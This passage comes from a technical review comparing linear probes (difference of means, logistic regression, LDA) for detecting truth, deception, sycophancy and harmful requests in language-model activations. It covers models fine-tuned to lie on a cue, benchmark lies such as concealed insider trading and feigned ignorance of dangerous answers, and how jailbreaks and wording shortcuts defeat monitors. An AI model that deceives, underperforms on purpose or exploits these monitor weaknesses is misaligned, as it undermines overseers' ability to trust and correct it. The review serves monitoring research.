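Wagner's scoring method may have narrowed the other gaps. For most datasets, a probe only had to score the correct answer to a question above an incorrect one. This comparison cancels anything the question adds equally to both answers, including nuisance features that would otherwise separate a good estimator from a poor one. A monitor usually has only one answer to score, so it can't make this comparison.

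Probes transferred best between datasets from the same source paper. Those trained on one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the city statements joined by "and", transferred better than those trained on any of the other 17, and neither Wagner nor Marks could explain why. The prompt format may also have mattered. One group of datasets ended with an extra phrase about how plausible the answer was, and Wagner suspected that probes trained on the other datasets had overfitted to the token at which an answer becomes true or false.

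Wagner also tested the probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers often sound likely because they repeat common misconceptions. By this test, 94.6% of the probes that recovered more than 80% detected something beyond likelihood. Many of them still did worse than asking the model with a suitable prompt.

### Why LDA came last

Wagner first suspected a bug, but the code called the LDA routine in scikit-learn, a standard software library. LDA also did well on new questions from the dataset it was trained on and fell behind only on other datasets. Marks replied that he had found "the same thing", with LDA improving results in-distribution but generalizing worse than the difference of means.

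A small sample is the likely explanation. Activations in this model have 5,120 dimensions, but 400 questions with two answers each would supply only 800 examples. The scikit-learn routine applies no shrinkage by default, and Wagner does not mention using any. Under the earlier assumptions of evenly spread variation and a Δ of 3, LDA with a pseudo-inverse would have an AUROC of at most 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the difference of means.

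But that calculation applies to test data that match the training data, and LDA did well on such data, so estimation error alone can't be the explanation. Because all the questions in each dataset share a template, it is more likely that a few strong nuisance features dominate the dataset and that LDA learned to cancel them.

The trouble would then come from directions in which the training examples hardly vary. LDA gives a direction with a variance of 0.01 a multiplier 100 times that of a direction with a variance of 1. This does no harm while the variance stays that low, but on a dataset with another template it might rise to 1, and the direction's noise could dominate the score. If the average variance is 1, shrinkage at α = 0.5 would cut the ratio of the multipliers from 100 to about 2.

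On this account, the lack of shrinkage did cause much of LDA's poor transfer, though mainly by making LDA sensitive to new kinds of variation. Logistic regression is consistent with this explanation, since it also tilts away from δ yet transferred about as well as the other methods, so tilting alone isn't enough to cause poor transfer. Rerunning Wagner's experiment with several values of α would settle the question. Marks's observation can't settle it, because his largest training set of true and false statements had about 3,200 examples, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of his smallest model. Both found only that LDA transfers badly when it has fewer training examples than dimensions.

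### As the test data move away

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used far more training data in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 sets of correct and incorrect answers, trained on up to 800 examples from each of 41 datasets, and tested on the other eight, which cover trivia and science questions, news summaries and sentence completion.

Their probes read the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, rather than the residual stream. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, kept the heads that did best on validation data and joined their outputs into one long vector. The table shows average accuracy in percent for this model, where guessing gives 50%:

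| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets, including the tested ones | Eight datasets | 79.1 | 71.6 |
| Other tasks, plus other datasets for the same task | Eight datasets | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| Other tasks only | Eight datasets | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| TruthfulQA only | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA only | Eight datasets | 54.4 | 50.7 |

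In the first three rows, logistic regression loses ten points as the test data become less like the training data, while the difference of means hardly changes. Logistic regression had evidently learned details that help only on familiar datasets, and without them it did slightly worse than the simpler difference of means. On other tasks, the difference of means also led in Llama-2-13B-chat (73.9% against 72.6%) and by a wider margin in Mistral-7B (77.1% against 72.2%).

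In the last row, by contrast, the difference of means was the worse of the two probes. Both were trained only on TruthfulQA, and both performed close to chance on the other datasets. Even an estimator that resists overfitting will generalize poorly if the δ of its training set points in the wrong direction.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. For Llama-2-7B-chat, logistic regression was nine points ahead on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, but twelve points behind on XSum, another set of news summaries. When results vary this much, a one-point difference in the average over eight datasets is little evidence that one probe generalizes better.

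Accuracy isn't an ideal measure for this comparison either. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct whenever its score was at least 0, and their formula for the probes has no offset. A raw difference of means doesn't centre its scores on zero, so some of its errors, including those in the last row, may come from a misplaced threshold. Its lead on new tasks might have been larger if measured by AUROC.

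Other choices in this study affected the results more than the choice of estimator did. Probes on attention heads scored at least three points higher than probes on the residual stream. Training on more kinds of task generally raised accuracy on new kinds, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

### Models trained to err on cue

In all the experiments so far, the model reads a statement or an answer and has no particular reason to get it wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose instead fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" does. If a probe trained on the "Alice" prompts has found what the model knows, it should still identify the right answer in the "Bob" prompts.

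The first version of the paper, from December 2023, ranked the difference of means first for generalization, and people who cite the paper in support of that method are relying on this outdated ranking. The latest version, from August 2024, instead names logistic regression on contrast pairs as the best method. This probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in training.

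EleutherAI, where some of this research took place, used the same kind of models to look for something better than either the difference of means or PCA on contrast pairs. Its method chooses w as the top eigenvector of a weighted sum of four matrices:

αA₁ + βA₂ + γA₃ + σA₄.

A₁ is the variance of the activations within each side of the contrast pairs. A₂ rewards directions that give paraphrases of a statement the same score, and A₃ rewards directions in which a statement's score falls as its negation's score rises. A₄ is a multiple of δδᵀ and is the only part that depends on labels.

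Two familiar probes are special cases. If only A₄ has weight, the top eigenvector is δ. If A₁ and A₃ have equal weights, the sum is the covariance of the differences within pairs, because Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b). The probe is then PCA on contrast pairs. Intermediate weights give a compromise between the two probes, so the team could search for the best mixture.

The team trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard ones in Bob's. With a uniform template around the paraphrases, the AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.63 for the difference of means, 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs and 0.648 for the best mixtures. The team called all the effects small and the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

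The average over layers includes many where no probe works well, which lowers all three figures. At the earliest layer where probes became informative, nearly any weights worked as long as A₁ had its full weight. The contrast pairs also put activations at a token position that the fine-tuning hadn't covered. Still, the label-free method came within 0.02 of the difference of means, so even the labels added little on these tasks.

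### When context turns the direction

Under the theory of changed data, δ itself can rotate, in which case no estimator could find the new direction from the old data. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured such a rotation in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (*How Context Shapes Truth*, 2026). For each statement, they took the difference between the activations for a true and a false response, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without, and computed the angle between the two differences.

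In early layers the differences were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them dropped sharply in the middle layers but never reached zero. It was smallest around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

These angles probably overstate the problem for a probe. Each difference comes from a single pair of prompts, so it includes anything else that differed between them, and averaging over many statements would remove some of that. The pattern across layers is a reason to take probes from the middle of a model, where Wagner's results also began to improve. The effect of contradictory passages suggests that a truth probe trained on bare statements will do worst on prompts that give the model false information.

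## Head-to-head tests on deceptive answers

Whether an answer is deceptive depends on the facts and on the situation, including what the model knows and what its instructions or goals give it reason to hide. Two studies from 2026 compared difference-of-means and logistic regression probes on deceptive answers, each using the same model, layer and training data for both probes. Logistic regression detected deception better in both studies, but its lead depended on the pooling method in one and came from a single dataset in the other.

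### Pooling decides which estimator leads

Bajwa and Poesio tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours: deception, recognizing high-stakes situations, and sycophancy. They compared five probes for each behaviour. Four used either difference of means or logistic regression, with either mean pooling or the last token alone. The fifth used logistic regression with attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token.

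The deception training set pairs each of 306 true facts, cut off mid-sentence, with both an honest and a deceptive system prompt. Setting aside a fifth of the facts for testing leaves about 490 training examples in 4,096 dimensions.

There were two outside test sets for deception, AI Liar and Roleplaying. AI Liar has 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version. In one scenario, a sales assistant assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The answer is identical in both versions, and only the system prompt shows whether the shirt is cotton. Roleplaying has 371 scenarios, each with two different answers. In one scenario, a student who missed a deadline admits to poor time management in one answer and invents a grandmother's operation in the other.

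For high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio trained on synthetic single prompts and tested on 2,984 real conversations. For sycophancy, they trained on replies to a professor's claims about cities, companies and similar subjects, and tested on replies to claims about arithmetic. The table shows the AUROC on each outside test set:

| Test set | Difference of means, mean pooling | Logistic regression, mean pooling | Difference of means, last token | Logistic regression, last token | Logistic regression, attention |
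|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.818 | 0.989 |
| Roleplaying | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.554 | 0.657 |
| Both deception sets | 0.679 | 0.722 | 0.696 | 0.571 | 0.685 |
| High stakes | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.861 |

The combined deception score mostly reflects Roleplaying, which supplies 742 of the 796 examples. Logistic regression with mean pooling did best there, but its 95% interval (0.67 to 0.74) overlaps with that of the best difference of means (0.63 to 0.71). Its lead is clearer on high-stakes conversations, where its interval (0.76 to 0.79) is entirely above that of the mean-pooled difference of means (0.72 to 0.75). These intervals reflect only the choice of test examples, so training on different facts could change the scores by more than the intervals suggest.

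Bajwa and Poesio conclude that logistic regression detects deception and high stakes better than the difference of means does, and that the order reverses for sycophancy. They suspect that the data partly explain the reversal. The table suggests, more specifically, that the order depends on which tokens the probe reads. With mean pooling, logistic regression leads on sycophancy too. With the last token, the difference of means leads on all four separate test sets, though only by 0.001 on high stakes. Sycophancy looks like an exception because its replies differ mainly in their final word, so the last token is the best one to read, and the difference of means does better there.

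The cut-off training answers may explain why last-token logistic regression does poorly on the outside deception sets. A last-token probe is trained on tokens from the middle of a sentence but tested on the end of a finished answer, where activations vary in other ways. Logistic regression fits its weights to the variation in the training data, so this change should hurt it more than the difference of means. Mean pooling reduces the change because most tokens in a finished answer are also mid-sentence. Consistent with this explanation, last-token logistic regression beat the difference of means on held-out training facts (0.996 to 0.948) but trailed it on the outside deception sets (0.571 to 0.696). Bajwa and Poesio did not test the explanation directly, which would require training on complete answers.

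None of these probes would make a usable monitor for Roleplaying. At a 1% false-alarm rate, mean-pooled logistic regression caught 7.8% of the deceptive answers and mean-pooled difference of means caught 1.6%. On sycophancy, last-token difference of means caught 20.0% and last-token logistic regression caught 5.2%, a much larger gap than you would expect from the AUROCs.

The sycophancy scores may also overstate what the probes learned. In 29% of the candid training replies, the user is right and the model agrees. A probe that detects only agreement would score sycophantic replies higher than candid disagreements and the same as candid agreements, giving an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic replies have the same mix, only two of the five probes beat that figure, both narrowly. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut.

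### Standardizing, penalty and model size

The two estimators also received different inputs, because Bajwa and Poesio standardized the activations for logistic regression but computed the difference of means from raw activations. Standardizing alone changes a probe's direction, so mean-pooled logistic regression may have done better because of the rescaling rather than the fitting. Testing a difference of means on standardized activations would separate these two explanations and take almost no extra computation.

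They also used a single penalty, λ = 10, copied from Apollo Research's deception probe, so the comparison covers only one point between the difference of means and the maximum-margin separator. The same λ may also have a different effect for each behaviour. scikit-learn, the library they used, adds the penalty to the sum of the losses over all examples, so a fixed λ would be about six times weaker with the roughly 3,000 high-stakes examples than with the 490 for deception.

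Bajwa and Poesio picked the layer at which a mean-pooled difference of means did best on training data, then used it for every probe. This favoured difference of means, which makes the lead of mean-pooled logistic regression a little more convincing. But for deception, the layers barely differed on this criterion, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. They chose layer 12 because it reached 1.000, and such a small difference is a poor guide to how layers will rank on new kinds of lie.

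Model size also matters. Apollo's logistic regression probe, which inspired this design, scored 0.964 on Roleplaying in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.706 in the 8B model. Apollo also tried a difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive answers from text unrelated to deception, while the methods did about equally well at distinguishing them from honest answers. This fits the results on true and false statements, where the estimators converged as models grew, so the gap on Roleplaying may be partly a feature of small models.

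### Steering results for the same directions

Bajwa and Poesio also used three of the directions to steer the model, adding each one at five neighbouring layers while the model read a transcript. They then asked whether the assistant in the transcript had shown the behaviour. As in Marks and Tegmark's steering test, the effect is a share of the normal difference between transcripts with and without the behaviour. The table shows the effect at the highest strength, twice the average gap between the classes:

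| Behaviour and transcripts | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, held-out facts | 1.53 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, held-out training subjects | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

When used for steering, the difference-of-means direction had the largest effect for deception and high stakes. The attention probe's direction did better for sycophancy, probably because the probe had learned to focus on the word that differs. The other two directions came from averages over the whole reply, which dilute that word. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token directions.

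Two of Bajwa and Poesio's choices favoured the difference of means, δ. They selected the steering layers by its effect, and their scaling rule, borrowed from Marks and Tegmark, moves activations further along δ than along any other direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoided the scaling problem by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction still had only 21% to 64% of δ's steering effect in three models. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. The steering advantage of δ is therefore real, but it depends on the concept.

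Steering can also change how a model judges a transcript without changing what the model does. Bajwa and Poesio let the steered model write its own replies and had another model score them from 1 to 10. On Roleplaying, the deception score was 6.7 both without steering and at the highest strength along the difference of means. The same direction and strength raised the high-stakes score from 4.1 to 7.5 on held-out training prompts, but only from 1.7 to 2.4 on real conversations. The largest changes were in sycophancy. At half the highest strength, the difference of means raised the score from 1.1 to 9.7 on the held-out training subjects and from 1.0 to 9.4 on arithmetic, but the model's judgement of transcripts moved the opposite way and its replies became much less coherent. Because the two measures disagree so much, the steering results are little help in choosing a direction for a monitor.

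### Seven kinds of lie

AI Liar and Roleplaying consist of prewritten answers, so the probed model reads lies that it did not tell. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on lies that models produce themselves. As Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, describe it, the benchmark holds 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models in seven sets:

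| Set | The lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model says something false because its instructions tell it to |
| Convincing game | Told to convince the user, the model claims something about itself that it normally denies, such as being human |
| Insider trading | The model conceals that it traded on inside information |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a question on a dangerous subject that it answers correctly in neutral conditions |
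| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it has shown it can answer |
| Gender secret | A model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it |
| Soft trigger | A fine-tuned model answers falsely when a certain kind of phrase appears in the prompt |

Some of the labels for Llama-3.3-70B's harm-pressure choices are doubtful, so AUROC differences of a few hundredths on that set mean very little. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the labels, its judgments differed from 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If the checking model were always right, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 on that set.

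### Seven probes on Mistral and Gemma

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai compared seven kinds of probe on four of these sets. They trained the probes on benchmark-style examples of honest and deceptive answers, plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive chat replies. In the main comparison, all the DolusChat lies were fabrications. The probes used activations from one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

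Besides the difference of means and logistic regression, they tested a two-dimensional truth subspace. This method projects each activation onto two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negated, and classifies the result. It is meant to stop a probe from confusing falsehood with the word "not". Each cell gives the AUROC at the shallower and then the deeper layer:

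| Test set | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Two-dimensional truth subspace | Logistic regression on a follow-up question | Same, trained on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
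| Knowledge report | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

Logistic regression's average AUROC of 0.47 is worse than guessing, so its lead of 0.06 over the difference of means is no reason to use it. The whole lead comes from the convincing game. On the other three sets, logistic regression averages 0.36 and the difference of means 0.37. The truth subspace beats logistic regression by 0.01, mostly because of one gender-secret score, and the study reports no significance tests. A nonlinear probe that also used products of features averaged 0.42, so extra flexibility didn't solve the problem.

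On harm-pressure choices, the layer matters far more than the estimator. The two estimators' scores never differ by more than 0.02, but moving to the deeper layer cuts both in half.

The convincing game is the exception, with 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.44 for the difference of means at the deeper layer. The study gives no specific reason for this gap. It reports the probes' learning rate and number of training passes but not the penalty strength, so it is unclear how much its logistic regression differs from the difference of means. The set itself isn't hard, since *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an AUROC of 0.984 on it for a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B, trained with generic honest and dishonest prompts. That probe also used a different model and layer, but the result suggests that the DolusChat training data were a poor match for these lies.

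Moustafa and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-27B with all three DolusChat categories (fabrication, omission and exaggeration). Logistic regression again beat the difference of means on the convincing game (0.67 against 0.53) and on gender secrets (0.51 against 0.44), while the two were within 0.02 on the harm-pressure sets. They then replaced the activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a small number of features from a large dictionary. The difference of means rose to 0.63 on the convincing game, and logistic regression stayed at 0.67. The gap between the two methods therefore depends on both the lie and how the data represent it.

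These probes may not have been tested on the probed model's own lies. Gemma-2-27B is not one of the four models in Liars' Bench, so it was presumably processing text that other models had written. Mistral's convincing-game scores may also come from other models' text, because *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, lists no convincing-game data for Mistral. A label that records what one model believed may not apply to another model processing the same text.

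### The effect of training on the test source

The last column of the table shows that Mistral's activations contain information that separates the classes. But the 0.93 isn't directly comparable with the 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression, because the two probes read different tokens. To get the 0.93, Moustafa and colleagues appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in "No" as the model's answer, and read the activation at that point. They trained the probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half.

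The follow-up probe in the column before it is a fairer comparison because it also applies logistic regression to the answer "No". With training data from elsewhere, it averaged 0.41. Changing only the source of the training data therefore raised the average by about 0.52, compared with 0.06 for switching from the difference of means to logistic regression. Not all of that gain comes from learning about lying, since a probe trained on half of a dataset can also learn the dataset's topics and wording.

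The type of lie in the training data also mattered, but no type was best on every test set. At the shallower layer, logistic regression did best on the convincing game when trained on exaggerations, on harm-pressure choices when trained on fabrications, on knowledge reports when trained on omissions, and on gender secrets when trained without any DolusChat data. The full mixture was not the best on any set, so more variety in the training data doesn't always help.

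### Why denials of knowledge reverse the ranking

On knowledge reports, the difference of means, logistic regression and the truth subspace all had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.19, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Liars' Bench's own probe, which was trained on honest and deceptive instructions instead of DolusChat, did the same, with an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama-3.3-70B.

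The wording of the replies could explain the reversed scores more simply than Moustafa and colleagues' conclusion that the model represents a fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of knowledge. A fabricated answer is a specific claim, while nearly every lie in this set is a short denial such as "I do not know the answer," and most of the honest replies are claims to know it. A probe that has learned to associate claims with lying and modest replies with honesty will therefore score the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies, whatever the model represents about its own beliefs.

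Al Zami and colleagues measured how well wording alone separates lies from honest answers. In Llama's knowledge reports, 125 of 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with 135 of 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial as a lie, without using activations, has an AUROC of 0.916. The opposite rule, which treats denials as honest, has an AUROC of 0.084. The proportions in Mistral's data may differ, but a probe can have an AUROC of 0.13 without an inverted representation of deception.

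Al Zami and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes on honest and deceptive instructions at layers 20 and 40 of Llama-3.3-70B. On knowledge reports, the probes' AUROCs were 0.109 and 0.936, respectively, but the 97.5th percentile for 1,000 random directions at layer 40 was 0.926. When the researchers kept only replies that were the same denial word for word, the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, compared with 0.733 for random directions. The probe still scored higher than random directions, but it might have been detecting differences between the questions, because lies and honest denials followed different ones. Despite its AUROC of 0.936, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

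Directions built from role-play, which use no labelled lies, also respond mainly to wording on this set. Reversing a probe's sign would lower Mistral's score on the convincing game from 0.84 to 0.16, so it would help only if the kind of lie were known in advance. The difference of means and logistic regression fail in the same direction, so the choice between them makes almost no difference here.

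### The missing test of LDA with shrinkage

Neither comparison included LDA, and there appears to be no published test of LDA with shrinkage on deceptive answers. Such a test would be useful because shrinkage covers the range between the difference of means and full LDA. Cooney and colleagues came close to comparing estimators systematically. For each model, they searched over layers and over three kinds of classifier, which were the difference of means, logistic regression and a small neural network, but not LDA. Their headline results are for the selected probes, so they don't isolate the effect of the estimator.

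The nearest evidence comes from other concepts. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ on true and false answers to TruthfulQA and on positive and negative restaurant and business reviews. In all three of their models, detection was best when λ was close to the average variance of a dimension, which is the same as α = 0.5. AUROC at that setting was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which used 400 training examples per concept, found smaller gains in most cases. LDA improved on the difference of means by 0.002 in 54 easy cases and by 0.117 in 22 hard ones, and it scored close to logistic regression.

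Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied how to detect when a model has made something up, a task closer to lie detection. LDA with shrinkage closed about 73% of the gap between a classifier that uses a single dimension and one that uses them all. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex designs.

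These results make shrinkage worth trying on deception, but they don't show that it would work on a new kind of lie. Sadeghi and Becker tested on held-out examples from the training datasets, and so did *Geometric Evolution Maps*. In Wagner's experiments, LDA without shrinkage also did well on such examples but came last on other datasets. Adding LDA at several values of α to Bajwa and Poesio's comparison would require no new activations, and the results on Roleplaying would show whether using the covariance still helps when the lies change.

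## Experiments on harmful requests, refusal and sabotage

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the activations on such a request usually reflect both that it is harmful and that the model is about to refuse. Researchers have mostly trained probes on data in which the model refuses the harmful requests. But a monitor is most useful when the model doesn't refuse a harmful request, because the model may then be about to help with it.

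### The refusal direction

The standard way to find a refusal direction is a difference of means. Andy Arditi and colleagues popularized it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), extracting one such vector from each chat model they studied. Later work uses the same method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes the activation at the last token of each of 450 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and 450 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. It then subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one and scales the result, δ, to a length of 1. The choice of layer and token matters because each combination gives a different δ. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) collects a candidate from every layer at the tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction.

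The labels in this recipe describe the request, not the model's answer. But chat models refuse nearly all openly harmful requests, as Arditi and colleagues found with a set of 100, so δ reflects both harm and refusal. It also reflects any difference in style between AdvBench and Alpaca. These studies are mainly about what makes a model refuse, so they offer little evidence on how well δ detects harmful requests from a new source.

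### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the full prompt. At each of these tokens, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the activations of harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

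A difference of means at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and one at the end of the prompt gives a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, so moving an activation one unit along the harmfulness direction would raise its score along the refusal direction by about 0.1.

The harmfulness and refusal directions also affect the model differently. Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal result is hard to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that can express refusal. In a discussion of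 the work, Zhao and colleagues said that the refusal direction may trigger words of refusal rather than a real decision to decline.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a harmful request, are a serious problem for a probe trained on refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. A refusal probe would therefore give jailbreaks low scores and mostly catch harmful requests that the model refuses anyway. It would also flag harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake.

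If the model refuses every harmful training request and accepts every harmless one, harm and refusal have identical labels, so a different estimator wouldn't separate them. Reading the activation at the end of the instruction should help, as should adding training examples in which the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

Zhao and colleagues used the earlier token for their detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation belongs with the harmful or the harmless cluster. If it picks the cluster whose average is nearer in Euclidean distance, Latent Guard is a difference-of-means probe with its threshold halfway between the averages. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. It also kept working after Zhao and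 colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The comparison with Llama Guard 3 doesn't test other ways of fitting a probe, so it supports the choice of token more than the difference of means.

Harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did, so a harmfulness probe trained on one category may transfer less well to another. *HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its answer, so a harmfulness probe may not work on every jailbreak.

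### Probes that react to the form of a request

A probe can also learn how harmful requests are usually phrased. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on activations from the last token and last layer of seven models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three unfamiliar datasets: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications for the largest model in each family:

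| Model | Harmful training data | Held-out examples | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
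| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Probes did no better on larger models in these experiments, unlike in those on true and false statements. When trained on BeaverTailsEval, the probe detected 41.7% of AdvBench in Llama's 8B model but 16.7% in the 70B model.

Each unfamiliar dataset contains only one class, so these figures depend on the threshold as well as the ranking. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. Its AUROC on those two sets could still be as high as 0.90, if all the HarmBench requests scored just below the threshold and the rest of Dolly scored lower. But a misplaced threshold probably doesn't fully explain the results, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones.

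One possible reason is that Alpaca consists of instructions while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe could separate them by telling questions from instructions, and would then classify AdvBench and HarmBench, which mostly contain instructions, as harmless. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their other experiments also suggest that the probes rely on form.

In one experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each request with harmless ones and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude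 that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words.

The paraphrasing test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe that treats any unfamiliar wording as harmless would also pass it. The results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that these probes often make this mistake. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests would have been a useful control. Wang and colleagues also found that a naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on held-out examples. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by wording, though the probes may not separate them that way.

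These failures can't come mainly from probes confusing harm with refusal, because probes did about as badly on base models, which have had no training to refuse. They caught 33% to 47% of AdvBench requests on base models and 34% to 43% on the corresponding chat models. Reading the first or middle layer didn't solve the problem either. The models themselves could recognize harm, since three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of requests correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them directly.

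For Gemma-3-4B only, the study also tested logistic regression and a small neural network. Like the support vector machine, both scored 99.0% on held-out examples and about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. On paraphrases, the neural network scored 90.2%, against 82.7% for the support vector machine. Lightly penalized logistic regression gives nearly the same direction as a support vector machine on separable data, and the study did not test a difference of means, LDA or PCA. It therefore shows that these probes generalize badly, but not whether a difference of means would do better.

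### A direct ranking on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several estimators on the same data, although the task was to detect concepts in text rather than harm. It used 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer, with 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, which had to include the concept. The negative examples were the tested model's answers to unrelated instructions.

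The test sets had about 72 examples per concept and included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of a river bank, a hard negative might be about a savings bank. The table shows the average AUROC:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
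| Linear probe trained with logistic loss | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
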